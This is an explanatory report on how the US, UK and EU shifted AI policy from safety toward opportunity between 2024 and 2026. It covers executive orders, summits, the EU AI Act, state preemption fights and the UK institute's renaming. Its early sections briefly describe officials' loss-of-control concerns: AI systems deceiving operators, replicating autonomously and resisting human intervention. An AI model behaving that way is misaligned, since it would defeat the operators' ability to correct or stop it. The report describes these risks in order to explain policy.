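# How governments turned from AI safety to AI opportunity, 2024 to 2026

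## What did governments mean by AI safety before the turn?

Artificial intelligence became a subject for heads of government in 2023. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called that release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). By the end of 2023, the United States had an executive order on the risks of advanced AI, the United Kingdom had hosted an international summit and founded a testing institute, and the European Union had agreed the outline of a long law. From late 2024 onward, all three began to present AI mainly as a source of growth and national power. Judging how far this turn went requires knowing where they stood before it, in roughly the summer of 2024.

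### Frontier models and what could go wrong with them

Much of the policy of 2023 concerned frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, referred to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also to narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A relative definition works in a declaration but works badly in a law, because a company has to know beforehand whether a rule covers it. Rule-makers therefore used numerical thresholds.

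The number they chose was training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters (its "weights") to fit a mass of data. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the format that computers use for fractional numbers. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same arithmetic and a specialised model may be dangerous at a far smaller size. But developers know the figure early. *Recital 112*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

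Officials worried mostly about two dangers from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with the help of AI, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. British officials broke loss of control down into testable abilities: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously, and adapting to human attempts to intervene.

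Governments expressed more confidence about misuse than about loss of control. The UK government said outright that safeguards at the time could not prevent determined actors from misusing existing systems. On loss of control, it reported only that "some experts are concerned", and Donelan conceded that the existence of some risks was contentious. The case for acting on loss of control was precautionary from the start.

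### Executive order 14110

President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its best-known provision gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new powers over private companies, so Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

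Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applies the term "dual-use foundation model" to models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are useful across many contexts, and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against such uses.

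Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, reporting requirements depended on computing power. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if the developer used primarily biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

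A company above the line had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, with the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing by people who try to make a system fail or do harm, along with any measures taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, was to write guidance for that testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under this wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

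The reporting provisions in Biden's order gave the government information, but no power to stop a model whose red-team results looked alarming. Companies could still train and release models without a licence. Biden did ask the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people build such weapons, so stricter rules were at least under consideration in Washington. He also told the Commerce Department, under a different statute that covers economic emergencies, to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

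All of this takes up a small part of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Elsewhere, Biden asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing, the housing department for guidance on tenant-screening software, and the health department for a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI. Each federal agency was to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its own AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices included checks for discrimination and a human remedy for adverse decisions. Other parts of the order simply promoted AI, by seeking faster visas for AI specialists and advising agencies against blanket bans on generative AI.

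Because a president issued this order, a later president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's notes to the US Code.

### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the summit's declaration, including China, whose signature the organisers treated as an achievement. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and singled out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

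On the second day, a smaller group reached a more concrete agreement. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies agreed that it was important to test new models for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. The statement does not list China among them. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders carry out these tests, each within its own law. Nobody took on a legal duty, but the companies had now accepted pre-deployment testing by a public body, which had almost no precedent in software.

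To do the testing, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that April with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The UK government asked it to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations were to cover misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Ministers promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

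The limits of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) were just as explicit. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no say over releases. It depended on companies for access. Its expertise grew quickly for a government body, and within months of the summit it reported two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations.

The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it inside NIST and tied it to the duties that Biden had just given the department. It was to develop standards for testing models, ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director. By May 2024 the institute had a strategy, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo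 presented with a plan for an international network of such institutes and the phrase "Safety fosters innovation" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Her successors would argue close to the reverse.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Raimondo timed her announcement for the second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

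Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out how a framework should work. The company first defines thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It then assesses its models against those thresholds throughout their life, including before release, and explains how it will keep risks below them. If no mitigation can do so, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

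On paper, that last promise goes further than anything Biden required, since it covers development itself. But each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The commitments were voluntary, and no law enforced them. Some who welcomed them saw them as a first step. Bengio said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped that it would lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

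### The EU's AI Act

The European Union had already nearly finished its AI Act. The European Parliament voted for it in March, and the Council, where the member states sit, formally approved it on the day the Seoul summit opened, according to European Sources Online. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators elsewhere had issued.

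The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It permits "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or credit decisions, if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and allows for human oversight. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no new duties on most software.

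These tiers depend on how a system is used, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use, so lawmakers gave what the Act calls general-purpose AI models their own chapter. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on it, though the Act exempts free and open-source models from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, must also evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, mitigate risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Article 51, in the version at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold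 or of learning that it will. Lawmakers meant the number as a starting point, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* says it should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

Like the US and UK, the EU let companies release frontier models without prior approval. But of the three, only the EU had written down what companies must do about the risk and set penalties for failing to do it.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages. Under the original timetable, the bans would apply from 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most of the rest, including most of the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) and the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. This gave the EU two years to reconsider the rules before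 most of them applied.

### Several worries under one word

Officials in all three places used "AI safety", or a similar term, broadly. The UK government defined it as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. That definition covers both engineered pandemics and biased hiring tools. (The same document defines "AI security" much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, which is relevant to AISI's renaming as the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) The US AISI's founding remit was also broad, covering algorithmic discrimination and privacy as well as the testing of advanced models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). At Bletchley, governments included bias,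 privacy and disinformation among AI's risks, alongside catastrophic harm.

The breadth made agreement easy, but it hid a disagreement about priorities. When Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, signed at Seoul, he praised the industry for turning to "the most pressing concerns", which he listed as misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He did not list biological weapons or loss of control, although the commitments he was signing dealt with severe risks from frontier models. He and Bengio could both welcome the document while hoping for rather different things from it.

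It also meant that governments could easily drop some parts of "safety" and keep others. The concerns shared a name but had separate legal footings, staff and constituencies. A new government could remove the civil-rights half of Biden's programme and keep testing models for help with bioweapons, or cut back societal-impact research and expand work on cyberattacks. Whether that amounts to abandoning AI safety depends on which of the concerns one had in mind.

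A change of tone is poor evidence on its own that policy changed, because governments were already talking about opportunity before 2025. The signatories at Bletchley endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach, and British ministers presented AISI as a way to increase adoption. Changes in words, rules, money and institutions therefore need separate accounts. Words include speeches, summit titles and the names of institutes, and are the easiest to change. Rules are requirements that companies face a penalty for breaking, so the Seoul commitments, which carried none, count as words. Money is what a government sets aside and then spends. Institutions are the bodies that do the work, including their staff, their access to models and what they choose to test.

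In mid-2024, governments' statements, institutions and laws on AI safety were already out of step with one another. Britain had made the most ambitious statements and had a well-funded institute, but it had no binding rule for frontier developers. The United States had a binding reporting requirement, but the next president could quickly revoke it. The EU had by far the most law, but almost none of it applied yet.

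## What did the United States change in 2025?

The United States changed course faster than Britain or the EU because so much of its policy rested on one executive order. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Over the rest of the year, his administration replaced it with a new statement of policy in January, new rules for the government's own AI in April, and an "action plan" in July. His allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI and failed, and Trump took up the attempt himself in December.

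### Two orders in three days

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, 14110, through order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The new order lists 78 Biden orders and memoranda, with the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The preamble concerns diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy.

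Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January. Trump wrote in its opening section that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", which may explain the confusion over which order revoked Biden's Order 14110. But he later referred to 14110 as already revoked. The new order made "global AI dominance" the official aim of US policy, for the sake of the economy, the country's security and human flourishing. It contains the word "safe" only once, in the title of Biden's order.

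Most of the order consists of instructions to officials. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed the dominance policy, as far as the law allowed. The same three advisers had 180 days to submit an action plan. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

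### What lapsed and what carried on

The most important duty for frontier models ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports from frontier developers and owners of the largest computing clusters. The department had proposed a lasting version of the requirement, with quarterly reports, in September 2024. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, that proposal rested principally on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, so the revocation removed one of its two main legal bases. Trump did not bring back compulsory rules when he issued an order on frontier models in June 2026. The order set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

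Much else continued, because revoking an executive order stops it from instructing agencies but does not undo what they have already done. Memoranda, appointments and new offices stay in place until someone reverses them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the revocation left agency actions under Executive Order 14110 untouched, and that the order of 23 January only began a review of them. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and those posts remained. The US AISI also remained, though the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

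### The government's own AI

The budget office replaced Biden's two memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline. Such memoranda bind federal agencies and affect private developers only as suppliers to the government, but Biden's civil-rights programme for AI depended heavily on the two that were replaced.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit or public services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system's development must review. This testing is an agency's check on its own application and is separate from the pre-deployment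 testing of frontier models. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight, take feedback, and offer those affected a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

Agencies had 365 days to comply or switch the system off. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all the high-impact rules.

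Most of this came from the Biden administration. The new memorandum merged Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. Brookings compared the old and new texts and found more continuity than change: testing, impact assessments, human oversight and chief AI officers all remained, and publishing waivers was a new requirement. The list of uses that count as high-impact by default no longer included election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. Biden's compliance deadline, 1 December 2024, had already passed, so agencies gained more than a year to meet requirements that were already due.

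The companion memorandum on procurement is stricter than Biden's in one respect, because it bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also directs agencies to favour American AI.

Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official, said the memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). The same announcement promised "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which describes the text of the memoranda more accurately. The continuity that Brookings found is also in the text, which doesn't show how closely agencies followed it. Brookings itself warned that enforcement was the thing to watch.

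### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In its press release, the White House (2025) counted "over 90" federal policy actions. The text has 103 bulleted recommendations, one of them printed twice. They are addressed to agencies and specify no sums of money, so the plan changed no rule by itself.

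America's AI Action Plan opens by describing AI as a race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, so rules that slow American companies help their competitors. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology. The plan criticises Biden's executive order on AI because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This criticism is about what the order might have led to, since the order itself required no licences, only reports from frontier developers and the owners of very large computing clusters. The criticism has some basis, because Biden had also asked for recommendations on stricter rules.

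Sorting the recommendations by their main effect gives a rough picture of what the administration wanted:

| Main effect | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen a rule or a permit | about 15 | Repeal regulations that hinder AI; revisit the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements; speed up environmental permits for data centres |
| Fund or promote AI | about 50 | Build automated laboratories; retrain workers; give federal staff access to language models; export American AI |
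| Guard against misuse, failure, theft or rivals | about 40 | Test frontier models; screen orders for synthetic DNA; share information on AI vulnerabilities; tighten chip export controls |

Some of the plan's recommendations could fit more than one category. The five on building up the science of AI evaluation, for instance, would help companies sell AI as well as help the government check it. But deregulation isn't the bulk of the plan under any reasonable sorting. Most of the plan is industrial policy, and the protective part is far larger than the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" suggests.

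Of the roughly 40 protective items, seven concern export controls and getting allies to match them (two months earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it was rescinding Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports). Another eight deal with cybersecurity, secure design and incident response. Ten are close to the frontier-safety agenda of 2023.

The White House accepted that frontier models could soon bring "novel national security risks", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with developers, and asked federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work. It argued, partly on competitive grounds, that American models are ahead, so dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

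The White House begins the plan's passage on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) by admitting that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain a particular output. The plan proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A safety researcher might describe the problem the same way, but the White House had a different motive. It wanted to use these systems in defence, and unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake". The plan never treats loss of control as a danger in its own right.

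The plan's firmest language is on biosecurity. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar molecules only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify customers. It also asked for ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This requirement would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, but no recommendation in the plan would oblige an AI developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report the results or delay a release.

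The plan does propose a condition for AI developers, which is that the government should buy language models only from companies whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". It also calls for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Trump turned the purchasing rule into an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action*, the order bars developers from manipulating a model's answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists two more orders Trump signed that day, on exporting American AI and on faster permits for data centres.

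Some people who worry about frontier risk liked the AI Action Plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, was "particularly excited" about the passages on evaluation, interpretability and incident response. But Bullock (2025) also said in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

### The ten-year moratorium

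As the federal government stepped back, the states became the main source of new AI rules. The industry and the White House wanted Congress to override those rules with federal law, which is called preemption. Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in stopping the moratorium, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The senators were voting on a blanket ten-year freeze, so the result does not show that 99 of them opposed every kind of preemption.

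Three weeks later, the Action Plan proposed milder measures. It said federal agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) should examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own work. But it also said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

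Commentators disagreed about how much the plan's provisions on state AI laws would matter. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called the plan another attempt to stop states from making their own AI rules. Bullock thought it wisely rejected the moratorium's "maximalist position" and doubted that either provision would have much effect. He could find no significant AI-related federal funding going to states, and he thought the FCC's powers over telecommunications were unlikely to support broad preemption. Andrews's reading has held up better, because by December the White House had found federal funding unrelated to AI that it could use to put pressure on states.

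### The order against state laws

Trump signed executive order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It put pressure on states over their AI laws, because a president cannot block those laws alone. State law gives way to the Constitution, to acts of Congress, and to agencies using powers that Congress has given them. News reports nonetheless often described the order as blocking state AI laws.

It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the non-construction money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices,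 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) were to look for conflicts between state AI laws and federal rules.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May the Commerce list and the work at both commissions were still stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

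Colorado comes closest to showing a result from federal pressure on state AI laws. Its 2024 AI Act faced lawsuits from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and from the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement consisting mainly of notice requirements. EPIC said that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to establish whether the lawsuits caused the change, but the case suggests that federal pressure may have an effect even without a court victory.

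### The argument over one national rule

The administration's case rests on the number of different state rules. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "50 different state regulatory regimes that threaten to stifle innovation". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave a more concrete example at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers argued that small firms are least able to resolve such conflicts and that some services might leave the stricter states.

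His association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves little weight, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on the economist's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The conflict between age checks and privacy rules is better evidence, though it concerns online safety law more than rules on how companies build frontier models.

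One of the critics' objections is legal. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute welcomed the White House's proposals to Congress, but he also says that the power to preempt state laws ultimately lies with Congress.

A practical objection to overriding state laws is that Congress has so far offered little to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states act because Congress has not, and that they can test approaches for it to copy. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Texas, a Republican state, also has its own AI law, so the dispute does not divide neatly by party. Butler does not object to a national law in itself, but he wants Congress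 to match the strongest state protections and courts to settle direct conflicts in the ordinary way. The two camps are therefore closer on uniformity than they sound, but they disagree about how demanding the uniform rule should be and whether states should lose their powers before it exists.

### Preemption in December 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for what third parties do unlawfully with their products. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would still decide where data centres go and how state bodies buy AI. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* noted that Republicans had by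 then failed twice to attach preemption of state AI laws to unrelated bills and were planning a third attempt through a package on children's online safety.

The more serious effort was bipartisan. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built. In exchange, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

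In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden set in the order Trump revoked. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change the bill's standards from a maximum to a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

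At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and the FTC's statement is still a proposal. If Congress sets a national minimum standard, it will be the first that companies have to meet, and they will still have to follow stricter rules in states that have them.

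## Why did the United Kingdom rename its AI Safety Institute and put off its AI bill?

Labour took office in July 2024 with a manifesto commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary when Labour won, had also pledged to put the AI Safety Institute on "a statutory footing", meaning that an act of Parliament would establish it, and to make frontier developers release their safety data. Keir Starmer's government ended two years later without having introduced its AI bill, and the institute, which had been renamed by then, still had no statutory basis.

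### What the bill was meant to do

In a King's Speech, the monarch reads out the laws that a British government plans for the coming session of Parliament. Labour's first, on 17 July 2024, was already more cautious than the party's manifesto. The King said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Euronews (2024) noted that the speech included no AI bill, although many people had predicted one. That November, Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

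Kyle gave MPs a fuller account on 3 December, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The bill would turn an existing voluntary code for frontier developers into law without changing its content. It would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Kyle argued that nobody could go on television and justify leaving a technology this powerful to a voluntary code. He said the institute's new status would stop "any Minister of the day, including me" from playing games.

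Putting the code into law might have changed less than "binding regulation" implies. If Kyle meant the Seoul commitments, companies would still have set their own thresholds. The law could have punished a company for breaking its promises, but it would have done little to constrain a company that had promised little. Computing's later article *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* describes a stronger bill, which would have required developers to give the institute their models for testing. That would have been a new power, since access had been voluntary.

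### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In his first week in office, Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Rishi Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, to plan how Britain could make the most of AI for economic growth. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations, many of them on data centres, computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services. Starmer agreed to take all of them forward.

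Clifford saw regulators partly as a means to growth. He recommended that the government fund them to acquire AI expertise, and that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in its sector. If this proved insufficient, he suggested that the government consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. Having to report on growth each year gives a regulator a reason to say yes more often, but it doesn't change the laws the regulator enforces. Clifford also wanted the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, so he did not treat growth and testing as conflicting goals.

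For a few weeks that winter, the government's official position was to have both his plan and the bill. By 17 January, it had replied to a select committee report on AI, agreeing that AI needed its own legislation and promising to publish a consultation "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

### From safety to security

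Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the same week Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), whose work would include studying how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

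Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote with more detail to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee. He said other parts of his department would deal with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, or ways of checking that people can rely on a system. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The press release had not mentioned loss of control, but Kyle's letter cited the International AI Safety Report on the possibility that danger might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

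The press release did announce an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, which Clifford had proposed a month earlier, had negotiated it. The two sides would share insights on using AI in public services and look for ways to speed up scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would explore how Claude could help government agencies and keep working with the institute on evaluations. The department announced no sum of money or deadline. It hoped to reach similar agreements with other leading companies. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* likened the agreement to a memorandum of understanding.

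### What the new name meant

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, presented the renaming as continuity, saying, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on".

This is right about misuse, since the institute had planned such tests from the start, but its original remit also covered societal impacts. Kyle's wording also varied. He told Onwurah that the institute *will not* focus on bias, which sounds like a change, but told Parliament the same day that its work *does not* centre on bias, as if it never had.

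The documents fit a narrowing of remit better, but only for social harms such as bias. As Kyle described them, neither of the programmes he named as responsible for bias work tests frontier models before release. It is therefore unclear which public body was supposed to find out beforehand if a new frontier model discriminated against some of its users. In other respects the remit grew. It now included fraud and abuse images, which police forces deal with every day and which are quite different from the catastrophic risks that brought governments to Bletchley. Loss of control also stayed in the remit, though only the letter and the statement mentioned it, and far fewer people will have read those than the press release.

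The new name may also have been a signal to Washington, but the evidence is circumstantial. Only days earlier in Paris, Vice President Vance had attacked regulation. Bias and online speech were also the parts of "AI safety" that Trump's administration liked least, as its later order against "woke AI" showed. In his written statement, Kyle praised American companies, which he said had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". Computing took the renaming and the refusal to sign in Paris together as hints that Britain was moving toward the American approach. But Kyle never gave that as a reason in the press release, the letter or the statement, and his instruction to test every model, open or closed, applied to American companies too.

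There is clearer evidence that the change was a signal to industry. Kyle's department used a single press release, with "unleash growth" in its title, to announce both the institute's new focus and a partnership with one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The department said that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its uptake.

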